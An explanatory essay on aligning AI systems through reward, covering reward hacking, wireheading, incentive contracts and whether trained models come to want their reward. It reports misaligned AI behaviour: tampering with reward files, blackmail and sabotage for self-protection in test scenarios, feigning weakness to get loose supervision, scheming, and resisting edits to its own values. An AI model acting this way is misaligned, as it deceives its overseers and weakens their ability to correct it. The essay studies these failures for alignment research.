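# Aligning an AI system through its own reward: the proposals and how they fail

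## What reward is and how it differs from a directive

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what its designer, or the person it works for, wants. One familiar way to do this is to tell the system what to do through instructions, rules and written principles. A smaller line of work, called incentive alignment, arranges the system's rewards so that it gets the most reward by doing what the designer wants. The proposed rewards range from bonuses computed inside the system to tokens or computing time given to it. All of the proposals take the term "reward" from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a number that scores its behaviour.

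### Agents, policies and returns

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the learner the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. At each step, the agent receives some information about the state of the environment and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and the next state. One run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, is an *episode*. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. Learning means changing the policy.

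Actions can pay off late, so the quantity to maximise is usually the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot has episodes of three steps, and its designer awards 4 points for picking up a parcel and 10 for delivering one. The robot can pick up a parcel, carry it and deliver it, which earns 4, 0 and 10. Or it can pick up a new parcel at every step, dropping the last one as it goes, which earns 4, 4 and 4. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, delivering returns 4 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.1, and dropping returns 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84. With γ at 0.5 the figures are 6.5 and 7, so the best policy never delivers anything, even though the points are the same.

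Outcomes usually depend on chance, so learning algorithms aim to maximize the expected return, which is an average over the possible outcomes. Many also learn a *value* for each state, which is a prediction of the return from that state onward. A robot holding a parcel at the delivery chute is in a high-value state, though it has not yet earned the 10 points.

### Where the number comes from

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward coming from the environment. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call that picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate it to animals. When an animal eats a piece of fruit, the reward signal comes from neurons in its brain, not from the fruit. They therefore divide the environment into an external part, which is the world around the animal, and an internal part, which is made up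 of systems inside the animal but outside the part of it that learns and decides. Every reward signal comes from the internal environment. The same split works for a robot, where the parcels and shelves are external and the code that turns a scanner reading into 10 points is internal.

Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation can each depend on both the animal and its surroundings, so Singh and colleagues reject the idea that one comes from inside and the other from outside. The standard example of intrinsic motivation comes from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1950 described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Part of the attraction lay in the puzzles themselves, which were outside the monkeys. Food is the standard example of an extrinsic reward, but its pull depends on how full the animal is. Singh and colleagues ran experiments that searched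 for the reward functions that best served a measure of evolutionary fitness, and they conclude from the results that no hard computational line separates the two kinds of motivation.

So it is better to classify a reward by what determines its value than by its location. An *external reward* is set by the task or by people outside the system, such as the score of a game or a customer's rating. An *internal reward* is computed by the system's own design, such as a novelty bonus that shrinks each time the system revisits a place. Much of the literature calls this "intrinsic reward". The distinction is still slightly unclear, since a designer wrote the novelty bonus and a game score has to pass through code in the machine before it has any effect. But the bonus depends on the system's own record of where it has been, while altering the score requires someone to change the game.

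An internal reward is also different from a learned liking. A bell that always precedes food becomes attractive because it predicts food, and it stops being attractive if the food stops coming. Singh and colleagues treat curiosity as an innate reward, though some psychologists once explained it as a liking learned in this way. They point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such link, and that the chance to explore stays attractive even if food or comfort never follows. For the robot, a novelty bonus is therefore a reward rather than a learned value like the bell's attraction.

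### How reward reaches a language model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers train a language model on human preferences in three steps. A developer first trains a model that can follow a user's questions. People then compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts, as a score, how well people would like any given answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the language model is the policy. In a common design, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of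 2 points gives a probability of about 88 per cent. Lambert also describes instruction tuning, which teaches the format and basic habits of answering, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking whether, say, a mathematical answer is correct. Developers now combine all three processes. The *grader*, meaning whatever assigns the score, may therefore be a reward model, a program or a person.

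### Three roles for one word

"Reward" can mean a signal that changes an AI system during training, a quantity that the designer writes into the system, or something that the system itself wants. People easily switch between these meanings, and arguments about AI go wrong when they do.

Reward can change the robot's behaviour even if the robot has no idea of reward or desire for it. Suppose the robot is equally likely to turn left or right. It turns left and gets a reward of 3, when its average so far has been 1. A simple learning rule multiplies the surplus of 2 by a step size of 0.5 and by the 0.5 probability of the other action, which gives 0.5. It raises the robot's numerical preference for left by that amount and lowers the preference for right by the same amount. When the standard formula converts these preferences back into probabilities, the chance of turning left rises from 50 to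 73 per cent. If the reward had been 1, equal to the average, nothing would have changed. The rule uses the reward as a multiplier and then discards it.

According to the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever processes inside it recognise trash and move it towards the trash. Experiments are needed to determine whether training also produces a desire for reward.

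The difference between reward and a directive is easy to miss in the standard mathematics. De Font Reaulx notes in a set of slides that in a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, reward is both what the agent learns from and what it aims for. The slides give an everyday example in which the two roles are separate. Someone wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" on the label, and wants it less. Their desire changed because of an inference, without their tasting the doughnut and learning from it.

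A designer can also use a reward function without any training, by writing it into a planning program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted return. It makes some sense to call reward this program's goal, because the designer built the program to evaluate the reward function every time it chooses an action.

An employer sets a worker's wage in a contract but cannot write it into the worker's mind. The worker wants the money, mostly for what it buys. The wage may do very little as a training signal at first. Someone who has read the contract turns up on the first morning, before any pay has arrived to strengthen the habit, because they believe they will be paid later.

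The training signal is much more prominent when a rat presses a lever for food. The rat first presses by accident, a pellet drops, and the rat presses more often. The experimenter arranged for the pellet to follow the press, but evolution made food rewarding. The rat also seems to want the food, since it works less hard for it when full. An electrode in the brain can deliver the signal without the food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes the 1954 experiments of James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food.

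When a language model is trained on human ratings, the designer's reward is the score from a reward model, which is usually a separate network. Training uses these scores to update the language model's weights after each batch of answers, but the language model never has to receive them as input. After training, it keeps writing the kind of answers that scored well, even if nobody computes a score. Neither the training process nor this later behavior shows whether the model wants a high score.

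A proposal's requirements depend on the role it gives reward. A designer who adds a novelty bonus during training needs only a learning rule that responds to it, but someone who offers an AI an hour of processor time for good work needs a system that wants processor time, or at least acts as if it did.

### Rewards and directives

A *directive* is an instruction, rule or written principle that specifies what the system should do. The warehouse robot receives the directive "Take the blue parcels to bay three" before it acts, and the directive identifies the right action. A reward of 10 comes afterwards and only grades the action the robot took. The robot cannot work out from the 10 alone whether another action would have earned 12, so it has to try alternatives and compare. This is why reinforcement learning can take a great many attempts, while a system that understands language may follow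 a new directive correctly the first time.

A directive works only if the system can interpret it and is at least somewhat disposed to comply. A reward used in training requires neither, but it does require a grader that can tell a good outcome from a bad one, which is often harder to supply. A directive fails when the system misreads it, ignores it or follows it too literally. Training on a reward can fail even when the learning works perfectly well, because the reward did not capture what the designer wanted.

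In practice, people mix rewards and directives. Language models follow directives largely because developers trained them to, partly by rewarding answers that people liked. A grader can also turn a directive into a reward by scoring answers against written principles. An offer of payment, such as "an hour of processor time for every bug you fix", combines features of both. The system has to understand the offer just as it would a directive, but the offer works only if the system believes it and wants the processor time, and it doesn't rely on a disposition to obey.

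### Reward hacking and wireheading

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way the designer did not intend, without achieving the goal. The robot that picks up parcels and drops them all day is reward hacking, since the designer meant the 4 points to encourage deliveries. *Wireheading* is reward hacking that interferes with how the reward is measured or computed. Suppose a scanner at the chute counts deliveries and stores the total in a file. A robot that writes a larger total into the file is wireheading. The name comes from the rats with electrodes.

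Africa and Ting think the distinction matters because the remedies differ. To fix ordinary reward hacking, the designer needs a better specification, such as one that rewards only deliveries. That would not stop a robot that can edit the file from recording extra deliveries. They argue that preventing wireheading requires systems that do not control their own reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

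Authors draw the line in different places:

- Africa and Ting make wireheading a subset of reward hacking, although they also describe reward hacking as exploiting a measure that works as designed, which would seem to leave wireheading out.
- *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) puts the two side by side. Exploiting a badly specified objective goes under "reward hacking", "reward gaming" or "specification gaming", and direct manipulation of the reward channel under "wireheading" or "reward tampering".
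- *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with specification gaming and makes its cut elsewhere, between a flawed reward and a badly constrained environment whose glitches let the agent bypass the challenge. It calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints define the task together.
- *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a finer division by Everitt and colleagues, between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. Rewriting the program that awards 10 points per delivery would be tampering with the function. Holding a photograph of a parcel up to the scanner would be tampering with the input.

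Under Africa and Ting's formal test, an action is task-focused if it affects what the grader observes only by changing the state of the world. In symbols, O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′), which means that, given the new state s′, the action a does not change the probability of the observation o. An action that fails the test and exploits the observation directly is wireheading.

The test gives a firm answer only after someone has decided which parts of the world count as the measuring instrument. In a well-known 2017 experiment that Africa and Ting cite as reward hacking, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Although this looks like interference with measurement, the gripper passes the test as task-focused, because its position is part of the state and the camera accurately showed how that state looked from the camera's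 position. The robot with the file can pass in the same way. If the modeller counts the contents of the file as part of the state, then editing the file is one more change to the world and does not count as wireheading under the formula.

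## The argument for aligning an AI through its reward

A robot that can edit its own delivery total can collect its reward without delivering anything, however carefully its designer chose the points. Anyone who hopes to align an AI through its reward has to assume that this will not happen, and has to assume three other things as well. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A capable system follows a directive only as far as something moves it to comply.
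2. Training on a reward makes that reward, or what produces it, the thing that moves the system.
3. The designer can build a reward that is highest when the designer achieves their goals.
4. The system cannot get the reward more easily in another way.

The conclusion is that a designer can and should align the system by arranging its reward, instead of relying on instructions alone. The system would then serve the designer by pursuing whatever motivates it.

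Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. If premise 1 is false, the robot may take the blue parcels to bay three because it understands the instruction. Incentives might still work on such a robot, but it would be easier for the designer to write instructions. If premise 2 is false, the robot may have been rewarded for deliveries in training but learned to pursue the green light that flashes at the chute. A perfect reward function will not help once that robot moves to a warehouse where the light flashes for some other reason. If premise 3 fails, the robot may pick up and drop parcels all day, and if premise 4 fails, it edits the file.

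Premises 3 and 4 overlap, because if a robot can raise its reward by editing a file, then strictly speaking the reward is not highest when parcels arrive. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ, as they do for ordinary reward hacking and wireheading.

The words "or what produces it" in premise 2 also affect how much the argument depends on premise 4. It depends almost entirely on premise 4 if the robot wants the number itself, but premise 4 hardly matters if the robot wants parcels delivered, because it then has no reason to touch the file.

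### Why advocates want a motive as well as a rule

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) makes the case most bluntly, proposing that AI systems be given an internal reward for kindness. Developers train language models on human approval, which Hewson argues mainly shapes surface behaviour and leaves the reasoning behind a model's answers opaque. Researchers are also adding internal rewards such as curiosity, or empowerment, which pushes a system to maximise its own potential. A curious system with no motive to look after people might explore something dangerous because it is new. Hewson uses the term "double misalignment" for a model that has no internal motive to be kind but has an external one to appear kind. Such a model may look selfless while scheming for power.

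This short position paper reports no experiments, and its reason for accepting premise 1 also casts doubt on premise 2. Hewson argues that internal motivation changes a system's algorithm, while approval training changes only its outward function. But the proposed algorithm adds the approval score to the kindness score and uses the sum to update one set of weights. If training on approval leaves other underlying motives unchanged, it is hard to see why training on kindness would change them.

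Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give a more practical reason, drawn from economics, in *Teaming Up with AI*. Someone who hands a programming job to a fleet of AI agents does not intend to read the result line by line. The instructions cannot cover every choice the agents will make, and nobody watches most of those choices, so the person needs agents that share the goal. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen call this "internal" alignment, in contrast to external control and monitoring. They admit that it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that the response depends on training.

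### Paying for what nobody can see

Economists have studied the human form of this problem for decades. A *principal* hires an *agent* and cannot observe everything the agent does. The agent does the work while the principal gets most of the benefit, so the agent is tempted to put in less effort than the principal wants, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The standard remedy is a contract that pays the agent for results.

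Suppose a courier can carry parcels carefully or carelessly. Careful carrying takes extra effort that the courier counts as a $2 loss per parcel. It gets 90 per cent of parcels there intact, compared with 50 per cent for careless carrying. The owner sees only whether a parcel arrived intact, and pays w dollars when it did. After subtracting the effort, the courier gains an average of 0.9w − 2 dollars per parcel by being careful and 0.5w by being careless. These are equal when w is 5, so any payment above $5 makes care the better choice for the courier, without the owner having to watch.

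Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment by Saig and colleagues that applies this reasoning to AI. A user pays a provider to answer a query but cannot see whether the provider used an expensive language model or a cheap one. Payment under the best contract depended first on the answer's length, which is free to check. The provider received 3 cents for a long answer. A short answer was sent to a stronger model for comparison, and the provider received 47 cents if the answer did well. Users were 14 per cent better off than under the nearest simpler contract, which based payment only on length.

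The provider in this experiment is a company, and companies already want money. To extend the result to the AI itself, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen assume that agents share their provider's concern with revenue and cost, by design or through training. Their preliminary evidence is a drop in the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its creator traced the drop to two changes Anthropic made, which were letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort to medium. Because Anthropic made these changes, they may be evidence about a firm's costs, but they don't show that the model values money.

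### Reward as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat the reward function as a contract. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would make premise 3 true, but people can almost never write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

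Contracts have gaps because people cannot think of everything, because thinking and drafting cost money, and because courts cannot verify some relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each cause has a counterpart in AI. Designers overlook side effects and economise on engineering, and some rewards would require solving learning problems that nobody can yet solve. The two conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, where a complete reward would have to correctly score every possible pair of prompt and answer.

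Premise 3 is therefore false if it requires a reward that is right in every situation. It could still be true if it only requires a reward that is good enough in the situations the system will meet, and economists have some advice on how to design one.

One idea is to "sell the firm to the agent". Suppose an intact parcel is worth $20 to the owner. The courier buys the business for a lump sum and then keeps the $20. The courier now earns, on average, 0.9 × 20 − 2 = $16 a parcel by being careful and $10 by being careless, and so bears any loss the owner would have borne. The equivalent for an AI would be giving it the true human utility function, but nobody knows how to write that down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version. A system that tags photographs on a social network could also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad publicity.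 This would have penalised the offensive labels that Google's tagger once gave to photographs of Black people. But revenue and publicity are still proxies for what people value, and a capable system could find new ways to score well on them.

Using the true utility function as the reward can even be a mistake, because of how developers train language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, consider the usual method, which rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. The method multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With the user's own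 values as rewards, the neutral answer rises only to 23 per cent, and the user's average value is 1.23. With exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 per cent, and the average is 1.69. Both sets of rewards are highest for the neutral answer, as premise 3 requires, but the exaggerated set moves the model further from its original behaviour. Wang and colleagues also warn that pushing the model too hard leads to reward hacking, so they cap the reward.

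Economists sometimes recommend weaker incentives when part of a job is hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weak reward for speed, because nobody can reliably reward courtesy to other drivers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's most interesting example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function has no term for vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract has no term for vases either, because courts and customs fill the gaps in human contracts. The person knows that whoever breaks the vase might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell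 and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need an AI that can consult such outside norms. On that view, rules and principles would guide some of the behavior that the four-premise argument leaves to reward.

### Misconduct, detection and the auditor's own incentives

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and cost of getting caught. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, carry this over to language models. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains something, written Ω, from giving a persuasive wrong answer, because ordinary training tends to reward plausible guesses. It receives r_A if it behaves well or escapes an audit, and the lower amount r_M if an audit catches it. With q as the probability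 of an audit, good behaviour pays when

q(r_A − r_M) − Ω > 0.

If good behaviour earns a reward of 1, getting caught brings a penalty of 1 and the temptation Ω is 0.5, the auditor has to check more than a quarter of the answers.

But the auditor needs a reason to check. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.2 for every audit and loses another 0.6 for flagging a good answer. Auditing is then worthwhile only while the solver behaves well less than half the time. Once the solver behaves well more often than that, the auditor does better by not auditing, and the solver again gains from misconduct.

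In the model's only equilibrium under these conditions, the solver behaves well exactly half the time and the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. Raising the penalty for getting caught from 1 to 3 halves the audit rate but does not change how often the solver behaves well, because that depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Training generally does not settle into this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training to keep the solver and auditor near the point where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to check.

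The researchers tested the idea with two copies of a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, wrote Python code, and the other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug. Either could abstain. The researchers valued a correct, unflagged solution at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected error at −1. A controller periodically chose one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently scored well on this measure.

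Over 80 rounds, the share of samples in which the solver offered wrong code fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. That was 52 per cent lower than the 59.8 per cent reached with the best fixed reward table; a solver trained alone ended at 62.2 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave wrong code 56.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward for correctness. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems, and it scored below even the untrained model on the researchers' own measure of value. Another solver, which trained alone and received a positive reward for abstaining, ended up abstaining almost every time.

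The researchers trained each variant only once, and they could grade programming unusually reliably by running the code against known tests. The result supports the claim that the auditor's incentives matter as well as the solver's. It is not evidence about whether either model wants anything. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely, and they do not claim that the model reasons about reward.

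### When preferences and abilities are both unknown

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a designer who knows neither what an AI prefers nor what it can do. An employer, by contrast, can usually assume that a worker wants money and has ordinary human abilities. The designer chooses a schedule of rewards and permissions that depends on what the AI reveals about itself, for example in tests before release. A "preference" here can be a pattern in the AI's choices, provided they are coherent enough to have one, and need not be a felt desire.

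An AI can fake a preference but not an ability, which helps the designer. A weak chess program cannot win by pretending to be strong. An AI can still hide an ability, as a strong chess program does when it loses on purpose. The designer has to make it worthwhile for the AI to report its abilities and preferences honestly and then to act as recommended. The designer also has to rule out combinations of dishonesty and disobedience, such as an AI that feigns weakness to get loose supervision and then does something dangerous.

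Whether tests help depends on how a system's capability relates to its alignment. If more capable systems are better aligned, the designer can give more freedom to those that pass, and do as well as if it knew everything about them. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the designer would like to restrict those that pass, which gives them a reason to fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues find that the designer can then do no better than to offer every system the same set of permitted actions.

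They also work out which behaviour rewards can produce. Suppose a robot can tell whether a parcel is fragile, but the designer can see only how fast the robot moves. The designer wants it to handle fragile parcels slowly and the rest fast. Without a reward, the robot prefers to go fast, and this preference is worth 1 to it with fragile parcels and 3 with sturdy ones. A bonus of 2 for going slowly works, because it outweighs the first preference but not the second. If the figures were swapped, the bonus would have to exceed 3 to slow the robot down with fragile parcels and stay below 1 to keep it fast with sturdy ones, so no bonus would work. A reward that depends only on what the grader can see can therefore shift the balance of an agent's existing preferences, but cannot always reverse their order.

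A designer can raise an AI's reward at no cost and without limit, which is an advantage over human labour. Bergemann and colleagues show that when several agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, a designer could in principle bring about any outcome by scoring each agent's reports about the others. They offer this as a theoretical benchmark.

All these results assume that the AI's payoff is the designer's reward plus whatever the AI already cares about, so premise 2, that the AI values the reward, is built in. The AI can misreport its type and disobey, but it cannot rewrite the reward schedule, so much of premise 4 is assumed too. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) addresses the danger that an AI would tamper with its reward. It proposes separate components to collect data, infer the state of the world and score how desirable that state is. Another component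 sets the reward. Hoang argues that this component should not simply pass the score along, because the learner could then corrupt the data or the scoring. It should also reward the learner for keeping the other components accurate and improving them, though Hoang says it is unclear how best to do this.

### Whether explained principles can supply the motive

Almost nobody would deny Premise 1 if "something moves it" covers any disposition, including a trained habit of following instructions. To show that reward is necessary, the argument must also claim, more controversially, that directives and principles cannot create that disposition. Recent work at Anthropic suggests that they can, at least when developers train the AI on them.

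*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI can protect itself or reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, did such things in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving properly in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Training it on transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The AI's conduct was the same in both sets, so the explanations seem to account for most of the difference.

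Training on conversations less like the test worked at least as well. In these conversations a *user* faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice produced a rate of about 1 per cent, matching the result of 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of misconduct. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

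Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which statement of principles their earlier training documents discussed.

These experiments count against the controversial reading of premise 1 but not the harmless one. Most of them trained the model to imitate text, without any reward, and its behaviour still changed in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, so the experiments don't establish what motivates the model. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name, so its good behaviour may depend partly on playing a character called Claude, which it can stop playing.

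Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Lindsey's remark applies to training on rewards too, although an advocate of incentives could take it as a reason to look beyond principles. When Kutasov and colleagues picked their training transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic then used for human-feedback training, the result was worse than the 15 per cent they got from a simple check for good conduct. They think the reward model, much like Claude itself, had a poor grasp of good behaviour in those scenarios.

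## Whether trained systems come to want their reward

Premise 2 holds if a robot trained on delivery points comes to want either the points or the deliveries. It fails if the robot learns to pursue the green light at the chute instead. All three robots behave alike in the warehouse where they were trained, so a designer cannot tell them apart by watching them there.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against expecting a trained robot to want the points. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A robot that was a reward optimizer would rather have 10 points in the file and no parcel delivered than a delivered parcel and no points.

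Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them does not make the person care about reward. If the person had instead gone out thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, that thought would gain strength, and they might gradually come to eat for the sake of the reward. Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading, but sees it as only one of many directions learning can take.

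Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, and the robot works out what the button does. If training has given the robot only trash-related motives, it has no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would strengthen a habit of pressing that it has no use for. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that a robot devoted to pressing buttons would stop collecting trash. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for much the same reason.

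Some textbook theorems seem to suggest that trained systems will seek reward, because they prove that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the highest possible return. One of them, value iteration, keeps an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes high values back to neighbouring states. If a hugely rewarding drug exists on the far side of the world, its value eventually spreads back to the agent's location, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replies that real agents do not meet the theorems' conditions, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon kill them.

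Selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce systems that want reward, though people also argue that it must. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns points only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects as strongly for a robot that wants to reach red objects as for one that wants points.

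These arguments show that a desire for reward does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. They are less convincing about how likely a language model is to develop that desire. Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do no planning. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also assumed a learner that has no thoughts about reward when training starts, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and exams. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than they seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one.

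Reward hacking alone does not show whether a model wants its reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests might want a high score, or it might just have learned a habit of taking shortcuts. Tampering with the reward itself would be stronger evidence that the model wants it. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gradually led a version of Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in far less than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

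### What a planning agent pursues

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an agent that learns a model of the world and a value function, which estimates future reward, and then chooses the plan with the highest estimate. Unlike a planning program that contains the reward function itself, this agent cannot use the designer's reward function to score an imagined plan. It has to learn what things are worth from experience, as people learn that they hate stubbing their toes.

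Byrnes pictures an agent with desires, which correspond to the value function, and a little demon that edits them. Suppose the warehouse robot's value function gives 10 points to a plan to take a shortcut through the packing area. The robot takes the shortcut, hits a trolley and receives −5. The demon notices the 15-point discrepancy and makes whatever the robot had in mind less appealing. But the demon does not understand the world, so it relies on crude rules and may make the robot dislike the packing area, trolleys or shortcuts in general. The agent and the demon together form a reward-maximising system, but the agent does all the planning, and it pursues whatever its edited desires favour.

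Reward could become one of those desires. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, where the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong drive, where it wants only reward. Almost all people seem to have at most the weak drive, since they like to feel good but also care about other things.

One reason to expect only a weak drive, if any, is that the demon acts only when a prediction is wrong. Suppose the robot learns early on that sending a parcel down the chute brings 10 points. It now predicts the points correctly, so the demon leaves its desires alone. If the robot later discovers that a number in a file also rises by 10, this doesn't improve its predictions, so it gains no separate desire for the number to rise. Psychologists call a closely related effect *blocking*.

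By the same reasoning, the order in which a system learns things strongly affects what it comes to want. A robot that knows about chutes before files is somewhat protected against wanting the number. A language model knows about scores and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so the idea of a good score could be the first thing that predicts its reward. Blocking might then protect the desire for a score.

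Byrnes's account also raises a problem for designers who want to keep steering an AI by changing its reward. An agent that knows about the demon will, by default, want to stop it, because new desires would lead the agent away from what it wants now. A person who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but would mind very much if they gradually stopped loving their children. The designer would therefore need the AI to approve of being changed. Byrnes leaves open whether a robot would try to seize a button that delivers its reward.

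### Why training may favour a desire for reward

The argument for expecting reward-seekers is that wanting reward would serve a system well throughout its training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) analyse which motives would cause training to strengthen those same motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

Mallen and Shlegeris treat an AI's behaviour as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations inside it that make some actions more likely. When an action earns high reward, reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns that led to it. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will bring about some result. To predict how well a motive will do, they draw a causal graph that runs from actions to reward, and from reward to influence over the AI's behaviour once it is deployed. A motive does well if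 pursuing its result also increases that influence.

One example is a programming agent that earns reward for each test its code passes, plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one of ten tests contains a mistake. An agent that only wants correct code passes nine tests. An agent that wants reward works out what output the faulty test requires, passes all ten, and writes in the style the reward model scores highly. It earns more reward, so training favours the desire for reward. A desire to see a high number in the log file is a less reliable way to earn reward. It works as long as passing tests is the best way to raise the number, but an agent that edits only the log gets no extra reward.

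In this model, no motive does better than the desire for reward, but two alternatives can do equally well. The first is a long-term goal, such as making paper clips for decades, which gives the agent a reason to score well now so that it can pursue the goal later. Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent with such a goal a *schemer*. The second is a set of narrow motives that together produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

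The desire for reward has an advantage over the patchwork of narrow motives when tasks vary. An agent trained on a thousand kinds of task may meet a new one that none of its narrow motives fit. If it wants reward and can guess how the grader will score the task, it can still work out the right action. Training also strengthens the desire for reward on every kind of task, but strengthens a narrow motive only where that motive applies. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns rather than just memorising texts.

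This argument is harder to dismiss than the simple appeal to selection that Turner rejected. If points and deliveries always go together, training does not favour a robot that wants points over one that wants to make deliveries, the motive the designer intended. But when the reward is flawed, they sometimes do not, and the robot that wants points earns more of them. A failure of premise 3 therefore also affects premise 2. The more often a reward function rewards the wrong thing, the more training favours systems that care about the reward itself.

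A developer can reduce this pressure by improving the reward or by changing the instructions. If training rewards code written only to pass the tests, the developer can explicitly ask for such code, so that the model can earn the reward while still following instructions. This approach is called *inoculation prompting*.

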